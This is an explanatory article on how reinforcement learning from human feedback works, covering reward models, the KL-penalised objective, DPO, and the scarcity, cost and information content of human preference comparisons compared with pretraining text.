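# Why human preference data is scarce next to pretraining text, and how reinforcement learning extends it

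## How human comparisons are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward specified in advance, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good poem. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. The present form of the method dates to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a person compared short stretches of a software agent's behaviour and the agent learned from a reward fitted to those choices.

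### From raw text to a trained assistant

Most later systems built on the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The method starts from a pretrained model.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it in the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model does little except continue text. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some notes about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later training stages,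 gives two sentences about Bush's presidency and stops.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. InstructGPT's came from hired labelers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only on this material, and it comes to answer questions instead of extending them. Demonstrations are slow to write, however. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that qualities such as tone or politeness often have no single correct answer. Choosing between two drafts is much easier than writing a demonstration.

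The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and labelers judge them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and every pair within a ranking counts as one comparison. Each entry in the resulting dataset contains a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer that person rejected.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, usually the fine-tuned one, and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the model on the comparisons so that it gives the preferred answer in each pair a higher number. The resulting function r(x, y) scores any answer y to any prompt x, including answers that no person has read.

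The **reinforcement learning** stage produces the finished assistant from the fine-tuned model, the reward model and new prompts, which have no human labels. The language model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small.

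Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often cycle through the last three stages more than once. By late 2026, this recipe was only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert describes pipelines with many more steps, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no human comparison is needed.

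### From choices to scores

A labeler's choice is a single bit, A or B, while the reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

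Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

Fitting the model means choosing weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

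and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the labeler in the example chose A, the loss is 0.31, and the pressure to widen the gap further is mild (proportional to 1 − 0.73, or 0.27). If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the pressure runs the other way, almost three times as strong. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute next to nothing. Disagreement between labelers is useful here: if 73 people in 100 pick A and 27 pick B, the average loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of about 1, whereas a unanimous verdict would push the gap ever wider.

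Only the differences between scores have meaning, and Liu and colleagues stress that comparison data can never determine anything more. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same choices as any other pair 1 point apart. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The model also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality, which is a simplification because labelers differ in expertise, attention and values.

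### What reinforcement learning maximises

With a reward model in hand, the obvious goal would be the highest possible average score. The goal that developers actually use has a second term:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the answers that the policy itself writes. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. KL divergence measures this movement as the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL penalty weight β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat.

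*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Without a restraint like this, training is more likely to cause overoptimisation, where scores keep rising after the answers stop improving.

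This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal policy is

ideal policy(y) = reference policy(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: start from the reference policy and multiply the probability of every answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) in terms of the ideal policy, and substituting that into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(policy ‖ ideal policy). The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy and the ideal policy are the same.

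If the two earlier answers, with scores 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible ones, and the reference policy produces each half the time, then three candidate policies compare as follows with β at 0.5.

| Policy | Share of A | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ideal policy | 88% | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Always A | 100% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

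Always writing A earns the most reward, but the penalty for moving that far from the original model outweighs the extra reward. At β = 5, the ideal policy would barely differ from the original model, writing A 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would almost always write A.

The ideal policy depends on the reference policy as well as the score. If the reference policy wrote A only once in a thousand tries, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 would still write A less than 1% of the time. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, because the reward only reweights answers the model could already produce.

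The ideal policy can't be computed directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and there are far too many to list. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the ideal policy by sampling answers and adjusting the policy in response.

### Best-of-N and DPO

Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy at all. It draws N answers from a policy, scores them and keeps the highest. The procedure still amounts to a new distribution over answers, so its distance from the original policy is measurable, and the usual formula for it is

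KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

That comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16, so distance grows slowly with the number of draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the N draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as is usually the case with long answers. It can be far too high when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value increases without limit as N grows.

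Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the ideal-policy formula so that an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends on Z(x). DPO then fits the policy directly to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, in which the Z(x) term cancels.

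### Fixed answers and fresh ones

In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers that exist before training begins. On-policy training instead uses answers that the current version of the policy has just generated. These answers must be evaluated during training, so in RLHF the reward model scores each one.

The terms can be confusing because RLHF can be on-policy, meaning that it trains on the current policy's answers, while its human data stays fixed. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) calls RLHF "offline" when people compare only answers from the starting model and the fitted reward model has no influence on which answers they see. In the online version, each updated policy generates the next answers for people to compare, and the reward model is refitted to all the comparisons gathered so far. InstructGPT fell between the two,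 since most of its comparisons were of answers from supervised models, but some were of answers from policies already trained by reinforcement learning.

Fresh answers usually help, but not always. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, found that DPO did better when each round used newly labelled answers from the updated policy than when it used a fixed set. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the better source of answers for DPO depended on the model and on how far its preference training had gone, and that training on a model's own answers sometimes failed.

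In every variant, people's preferences enter training through the comparisons, which are scarce. Pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens, while a set of human comparisons usually contains between tens of thousands and a few million. How can so few judgements steer a model trained on so much text?

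## How many human comparisons are collected, and why so few

Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows the gap most clearly because it reports both numbers for the same model: 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1,418,091 human comparisons. InstructGPT allows a rougher comparison, with the amount of pretraining text estimated from compute. Ouyang and colleagues put the compute for pretraining GPT-3, its largest base model, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. On the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens.

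| | InstructGPT (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | about 300 billion | 2 trillion |
| Demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 27,540 |
| What one labelling task produced | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers | a choice between 2 answers |
| Labelling tasks | 33,207 | 1,418,091 |
| Comparisons (pairs) | about 200,000 to 1.2 million | 1,418,091 |
| Pretraining tokens per comparison | 250,000 to 1.5 million | 1.4 million |

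The last row exaggerates the gap because it divides the number of pretraining tokens by the number of comparisons, and each comparison contains many tokens. In Meta's data, the conversation so far plus one answer averaged 798.5 tokens, and a single answer averaged 234.1. A comparison has two answers, so it contains about 1,033 tokens. All of Meta's comparisons together contain 1.46 billion tokens, so the ratio of pretraining text to comparison text is about 1,370 to 1.

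Even this ratio overstates the amount of human data. Conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and when one conversation yielded several comparisons, each comparison repeated the earlier turns. Models also wrote the answers, so labelers contributed only the prompts, a choice between two answers, and a note of how strongly they preferred the one they chose.

### Prompts, rankings and pairs

InstructGPT's count of comparisons is a range because its labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each answer can be paired with K−1 others and K(K−1) counts every pair twice. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 rankings contain between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs.

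The pairs within a ranking are not independent. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows without further judgement. In a ranking of nine responses, the 8 adjacent pairs determine the other 28. All 36 also depend on the same person's reading of the same prompt, so one misunderstanding can make many of them wrong.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each of the K answers to a prompt could be used in K−1 separate updates. They solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item. Ranking still saves labelers time, because a person who ranks nine answers reads nine texts, whereas making the 36 comparisons separately would mean reading 72.

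Conversations also make comparisons hard to count, since each turn can yield one. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, lowered an earlier estimate of what Meta had paid for its preference data from about $20 million to about $8 million. The earlier estimate had confused prompts with turns, and there were about four turns per prompt. Counts for the same data can also differ between papers. Touvron and colleagues list 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation data, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the data, reports 64,832.

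### Other published collections

The earliest experiments needed very little human data. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 700 comparisons were enough for each simulated robotics task, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Training on text needed more. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three rounds of collection at Anthropic, totaling about 162,000 comparisons. A conversation typically supplied four comparisons, which implies roughly 40,000 conversations. Early in the project, about 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data.

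Later collections come from volunteers as well as paid labelers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where users ask two models the same question and vote for the better reply. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, an open set of human judgements on pairs of answers. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a set in which users compared entire websites built by AI agents. Its developers believe it is the largest open set of its kind.

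| Source | What people compared | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) | Video clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 700 per robotics task |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Summaries of under 48 tokens | 64,832 |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Replies in a conversation | about 162,000 |
| *Chatbot Arena* (to January 2024) | Replies from two chat models | about 240,000 |
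| *ResponseRank* (2025), on MultiPref | Answers to 5,323 prompts | 10,461 |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) | Working websites | 6,858 |

All the later sets are much smaller than Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, though developers may well hold larger ones privately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the pretraining corpus size or the number of human comparisons for their current leading models, although OpenAI and Anthropic released the 2022 counts given above. Lambert writes in the textbook's chapter *Preference Data* that the balance between human and model-written labels is unknown for the latest systems.

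Open developers disclose more, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data along with an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent open sets of human preferences are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mix of human preferences from the labelling company Scale AI and judgements by language models. Current open training pools also mix sources. For example, *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model on about 109,000 pairs, including HelpSteer3's human judgements and pairs of programs made by inserting bugs into working code.

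### Comparisons have to be made to order

Some causes of scarcity limit how many comparisons a developer can get, and others limit how many it wants. The most basic supply-side cause is that pretraining text already exists. People wrote web pages, manuals and forum posts for their own purposes, and a developer only has to gather and clean them. Meta used publicly available sources for Llama 2's corpus, which had 40% more tokens than its predecessor's.

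People record which of two answers from an unreleased model is better only when a developer asks them to, and Meta's labelers also had to write the prompts.

Votes on internet forums are the closest thing to ready-made comparisons. Touvron and colleagues list 1,038,480 pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, almost as many as in their own dataset. They used open datasets to start training their reward models while they were still collecting their own labels. But forum votes compare answers that people wrote, and Meta needed a reward model that could judge Llama 2's answers.

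Chatbot users can also supply votes for free. Chatbot Arena was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, and at that rate it would have needed two to four years to match Meta's collection. A company with a popular product could gather votes much faster. Lambert gives an example of ChatGPT offering a user two replies to choose from, and notes that companies sometimes train on such votes and sometimes use them only to evaluate their models. User votes are therefore the most likely way for a private collection to have grown much larger than the published ones.

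### Judging takes time and sometimes expertise

In the 2017 experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to judge a pair of clips, so the 700 comparisons for a robotics task took between 35 minutes and an hour. Images are also quick to judge, which helps explain why image datasets can be large. *PosterReward* (2026) cites one, HPDv3, with 1.17 million annotated comparisons.

Text is slower. Two of Meta's average answers contain about 470 tokens, or 350 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them once takes about a minute and a half. For 1.4 million comparisons, that makes some 35,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work, before anyone has written a prompt, reread a difficult passage or checked a fact. (Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.)

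People take even longer to judge the work that AI agents produce. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* keeps only votes from users who spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes trying out the two websites being compared, so its 6,858 comparisons took between 114 and 1,143 hours in total.

Some comparisons yield no usable label. About 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties, which *ResponseRank* leaves out of both training and evaluation. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference level.

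Fewer people can label comparisons in hard subjects. Anyone who reads English can say which of two birthday poems is funnier, but judging two proofs or two fixes to a large program takes training. Lambert reports that buyers have to book labelling in mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and that the labelling companies are short of people. These companies tend to favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a new team may have to wait even if it can pay.

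### Prices and budgets

Published prices per comparison differ by more than a factor of ten. At the low end, the blogger jmamath, in *The Economics of Alignment*, uses $0.67, a figure from a 2024 academic paper, so a million comparisons would cost $670,000 before project management and quality control. The $8 million estimate for Llama 2 works out to about $5.60 per comparison. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert puts the current price per prompt at $1 or more, sometimes above $10. A label from a language model costs less than 1 cent.

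The estimates are hard to reconcile exactly because some cover only the labeler's time and others the whole service, but they are consistent about the rough scale of a project. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The collections of Stiennon and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues both fall within this range.

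Buyers discard some of the comparisons they pay for, especially those from the first weeks of a contract, when they and the labelling company are largely working out what the instructions should say. Price also affects quality. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons "for cost reasons", so they could not see where a second person would have disagreed.

Spending on human data has nevertheless become large. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Daniel Kang estimates that high-quality human data for post-training costs more than the marginal compute. Kang's evidence includes the revenue of Scale AI, which was about $870 million in 2024 and which the company expected to reach $2 billion in 2025. But these sums cover all kinds of human data, including prompts and tasks that people write to test the limit of what models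 can do, so a growing budget doesn't have to mean more comparisons.

### Labels go stale

A developer can reuse a web page from 2015 in every model it trains, but comparisons become outdated sooner because they describe a particular model's answers. Suppose an early version often gets dates wrong. Many of the comparisons will include one answer with the right date, and the reward model will learn to favor such answers. The next version makes few such mistakes, and its answers differ in ways that the old comparisons hardly cover.

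Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on an updated model's answers. Meta therefore collected labels in weekly batches and gathered new comparisons using the latest Llama 2-Chat models before each round of tuning. The 14 batches averaged about 100,000 comparisons each. Later batches were also harder to label. As both answers improved, labelers more often marked them as nearly equal.

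Staleness limits how large a useful collection can become. If a team buys 25,000 comparisons a week and each batch stays useful for eight weeks, the useful stock never exceeds 200,000, however long the project runs. Staleness also makes stockpiling risky. Teams must book labelers well ahead, and if the training software is not ready when the labels arrive, the model may have changed before anyone can use them. Lambert thinks developers have likely spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

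But the evidence suggests that old labels lose value gradually, rather than on a fixed date as the eight-week example assumes. Nobody has published the rate. Stiennon and colleagues retrained their models on all the comparisons collected so far. Meta saw no harm from keeping open datasets in its training mix, although their answers came from other models and people. Lambert considers labels on the current model's answers important, but concedes that the need for them "is not well documented".

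### Why developers don't simply buy more

Comparisons were a modest expense in the projects with published costs. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all their training runs cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Llama 2's preference data cost an estimated $8 million, out of $20 million to $45 million for the whole project, according to the same newsletter post. OpenAI and Meta could probably have paid for more comparisons, so the value of an additional comparison matters as well as its price.

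Each added comparison improves the reward model less as a collection grows. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling improves accuracy by about the same amount. At $5 per comparison, going from 100,000 to 200,000 costs $500,000, the next doubling costs $1 million, and the one after that costs $2 million.

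Touvron and colleagues found that reward model accuracy improved more slowly as they added data, but was still rising when they stopped collecting it. They concluded that more labels would have helped, and that a better reward model leads directly to a better chatbot.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, cast doubt on the second conclusion. They trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters on chat, mathematics and code, varying one ingredient at a time. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one helped on reasoning tasks, but the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. They suspected that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data. Gains in a reward model's ability to pick the best of several answers were also much larger than gains in the policies trained against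 it.

The clearest plateaus in the study concern data that needs no human labels:

- **Samples per prompt.** With the smaller reward model, the average score over five benchmarks was 50.7 before reinforcement learning. It reached 52.3 when the policy wrote 4 answers to each prompt and 53.0 when it wrote 16. With the larger reward model, the same change took the average from 53.5 to 53.6.
- **Prompts for the policy.** In training on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept climbing, but scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then hardly moved.
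- **Size of the policy.** With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model's training data, using 11,000 mathematics questions and changing how many questions and how many solutions per question they included. This time, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. At a given dataset size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse. The researchers advised developers to collect as much varied reward-model data as possible, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

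The study gives only indirect support to the idea that collecting more human comparisons brings diminishing returns. Its experiment on reward-model data used solutions that were objectively right or wrong rather than human preferences, and more data kept helping. But the study also found that standard reinforcement learning passed on only part of the benefit of a better reward model, which weakens the case for buying more comparisons.

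Later work suggests choosing data more carefully. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method for selecting the prompts used in policy training. Overall performance fell when the share of newly collected data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, which the paper attributes to a scarcity of good prompts. This result, too, concerns prompts rather than comparisons. *RightDiff* selects among the comparisons themselves. It uses 50,000 of its 109,000 pairs for initial training and only 5,000 for reinforcement learning. Those 5,000 come from pairs that the partly trained reward model judged correctly in two to six attempts out of eight, which excludes pairs it nearly always got right or wrong.

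Cheaper substitutes further reduce demand for human comparisons. Where a program can check an answer, developers can produce preference pairs automatically. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The preferred answer comes from a model given the full request, and the rejected answer comes from a model given the request without the letter rule.

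Language models can also label ordinary pairs. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, developed a method for deciding which comparisons to send to people and which to a model. When people labelled about 37% of the comparisons, reward models trained on the resulting data scored higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than those trained on all-human labels. Methods like this let a team reserve its budget for comparisons where human judgement makes the most difference.

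Supply and demand affect some developers more than others. A new team may struggle to get a labelling company's attention, and Lambert advises beginners to start with labels generated by models. Large companies can get human labels, and many in the industry regard these as a major technical advantage and a barrier to competitors, which also gives the companies a reason to keep secret how many they collect.

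## How much information a comparison carries

The number of comparisons in a dataset doesn't show how much a reward model can learn from each one. Information theory measures that in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so surprising outcomes carry more than expected ones. Averaged over the two possible outcomes of a choice, this comes to

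h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a choice between two answers is the entropy of the choice, which peaks at 1 bit when each answer has a 50% chance of winning. This limit is the same whether the answers are haikus or 300-page reports. The average falls when the reward model can already predict the result, to 0.47 bits if one answer has a 90% chance of winning and 0.08 bits if it has a 99% chance.

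More detailed labels can carry slightly more information. If labelers also pick one of four strengths of preference, each label has eight possible values and carries at most 3 bits. A ranking of nine answers is one of 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit for each of its 36 pairs. The maximum for all 33,207 of InstructGPT's rankings is between 19 and 77 kilobytes, depending on how many answers each one contained.

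### What labelers' mistakes cost

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every pair has one truly better answer, and that each labeler independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.726

which gives e = 0.164. A label with that error rate carries at most 1 − h(0.164), or about 0.36 bits. A million labels then carry about 45 kilobytes, roughly the disk space of 7,500 words of plain text. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would carry about 63 kilobytes if its labelers agreed equally often.

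The estimate is rough. A second group of InstructGPT labelers, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, which implies 0.44 bits per label. Labelers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If most people choose the same confident but wrong answer, they agree with each other, but their labels carry less information than the formula implies. Labels can carry more than it implies when some pairs are harder than others. Labelers who were always right on 45% of pairs and guessed on the rest would also agree about 73% of the time, but their labels would average 0.45 bits. Labels also overlap, so the thousandth comparison that favours the politer answer adds very little to the first 999.

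The calculation also assumes that one true preference exists. If 27 people in 100 really prefer answer B, treating their votes as noise discards information about what they want.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether a single scale of quality can account for people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gaps between A and B and between B and C must add up to the gap between A and C. Xing looked for violations in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chat models. Inconsistent loops, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, against 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). On average, the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. A single scale is therefore slightly wrong for the voters as a group, but it may still be right for each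 of them, because the votes pooled many people and prompts, which can create loops even when every individual is consistent.

A more serious problem is that an even split has two possible causes. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way people rarely notice, such as a subtle factual error. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one answer over the other are the true difference in quality multiplied by the labeler's attention. With no attention, the labels are coin flips, so each one has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about quality.

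Low attention increases the number of labels needed, because the information in a label falls with the square of attention. If people pick the better answer 55% of the time, identifying it with a 5% risk of error takes more than 80 labels. If they pick it 52.5% of the time, identifying it takes more than 320. Xing concludes that a few careful comparisons can be worth more than many careless ones.

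### Three ways to measure a pretraining corpus

In pretraining, every token gives a signal. How many bits that provides depends on what is being measured.

**Raw size** is the space needed to store the tokens. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates it at about 16 bits per token, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 used vocabularies of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

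A token's **entropy** measures how much of it a reader could not predict. Some tokens are much more common than others, and knowing their frequencies lowers the entropy to about 11 bits. Context lowers it much further. Ord estimates that a well-trained model gets about 3 bits from a token, while John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), puts the typical figure for language-model datasets at about 1 bit.

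**What the model learns** is smaller still. Some of the remaining surprise comes from random details, such as a stranger's phone number, and memorising them doesn't help the model predict the next document. The model's capacity is also limited. Schulman cites experiments on synthetic data in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could hold 17.5 gigabytes.

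| | Llama 2's pretraining text | Llama 2's human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Raw size, at 16 bits per token | 4 terabytes | 2.9 gigabytes |
| Unpredictable part | 250 to 750 gigabytes (1 to 3 bits per token) | about 63 kilobytes (0.36 bits per label) |
| Most that the model can retain | 17.5 gigabytes | about 63 kilobytes |

The numbers in the right-hand column fall so sharply because the last two rows count only the labelers' choices, not the model-written answers. The ratio of pretraining text to comparisons is 1,370 to 1 in tokens, but nearly 280,000 to 1 in what the model could retain.

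The capacity figure is the least certain number in the table. Ord assumes that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. If every bit used to store the weights counts, the model has 3 bits of storage per training token, which matches the estimate of the information in each token. If only 2 bits per parameter are usable, the capacity is just 0.2 bits per token.

### One score for a whole answer

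Reinforcement learning gives the policy far less feedback per token. An episode is one complete attempt, in which the policy writes an answer and receives a score. Schulman argues that each episode conveys a roughly constant number of bits however long the answer is. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest of them, each answer produces an update of the form

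update = advantage × (direction that makes this answer more likely)

The advantage is a single number, the answer's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. The update's direction has as many components as the model has weights, but the training program computes it from the policy and the answer alone, so any information in the update about which answers are good must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, an episode carries at most log₂ B bits of that information, however long the answer is.

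In one of Schulman's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, or about 660 kilobytes at one bit each.

The actual amounts are probably lower. A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate it carries 0.08 bits, and a policy that always fails learns nothing because every advantage is zero. Repeated attempts at one problem also provide overlapping information. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) uses a simplified task to show that K attempts at a question with one correct final answer carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 attempts that is about 5 bits, which would cut Schulman's total from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

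When successes are rare, a correct example carries more information than a verdict. If the policy would find a good answer once in a million tries, a demonstration of one carries about 20 bits. But finding that answer by trial and error takes about a million episodes, so the information per episode is tiny.

Ord compares these amounts with the computation they require. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before the answer is graded, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Long software tasks might take a million tokens per attempt, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token, compared with about 3 bits in pretraining. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will therefore be good at deepening particular skills but poor at producing the broad, unplanned abilities that came from pretraining.

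### What changes with a reward model

Schulman and Ord mostly discuss tasks that a program can check. A reward model's graded scores change the calculation in two ways.

A graded score can carry more than one bit. If training can use eight distinct levels, the ceiling is 3 bits per answer. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Chat answers are also much shorter than reasoning chains. Meta's answers average 234 tokens, so 3 bits per answer is about 0.013 bits per token. That is roughly 80 to 230 times less than in pretraining, a much smaller gap than Ord's factor of a million.

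The source of the bits also changes. When a program checks a mathematics answer, each result can add a new fact about which answers are correct, whereas a reward model's scores all follow from its weights, which developers fitted to earlier human labels. Suppose the policy writes a million answers and each score carries 3 bits. The policy could receive 375 kilobytes of information about the reward model, even if that model's training data contained only 45 kilobytes of human judgement. The 375 kilobytes reflect how thoroughly the policy has explored the reward model, and include whatever that model took from pretraining or got wrong.

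Other designs could exceed the usual methods' limit on bits per episode. *sft v rl* shows that a separate pass-or-fail reward on each of an answer's T tokens could carry up to T bits. Schulman notes that an agent could also learn much more from each attempt if it were trained to predict its surroundings as well as to earn reward. Many systems apply a KL penalty to each token, but this does not raise the limit because the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy.

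### Why a few bits can be enough

Comparisons can change a model's behaviour a lot despite carrying so little information, partly because the model can already produce the behaviour. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item from just over a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If a pretrained model can respond in a million different styles, 20 bits can identify the one that people want. At 0.36 bits per label, this would take at least 56 comparisons. Real comparisons don't divide the possibilities so neatly, so far more would be needed, but a budget of 360,000 bits would easily allow for that.

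The KL divergence gives the same number. If a policy goes from showing a behaviour in one answer out of a million to showing it in every answer, its KL divergence from the starting policy is at least 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits at 1.44 bits per nat.

Bits also differ in relevance. Much of what a model learns in pretraining has no bearing on whether an answer is good, and Ord concedes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. A reward, by contrast, concerns what the developer wants to improve.

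*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning can separate useful features from incidental ones. A demonstration contains both the features that make it correct and unrelated ones, such as a turn of phrase, and supervised training pushes the model to copy them all. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many new answers. Training repeatedly reinforces the features that go with high rewards, while the effects of unrelated features tend to cancel out.

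A model with random weights would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding, so it could not learn English through reinforcement learning alone in any practical amount of time. Pretraining first has to make the wanted behaviour common enough to be rewarded.

### How small the change to the model can be

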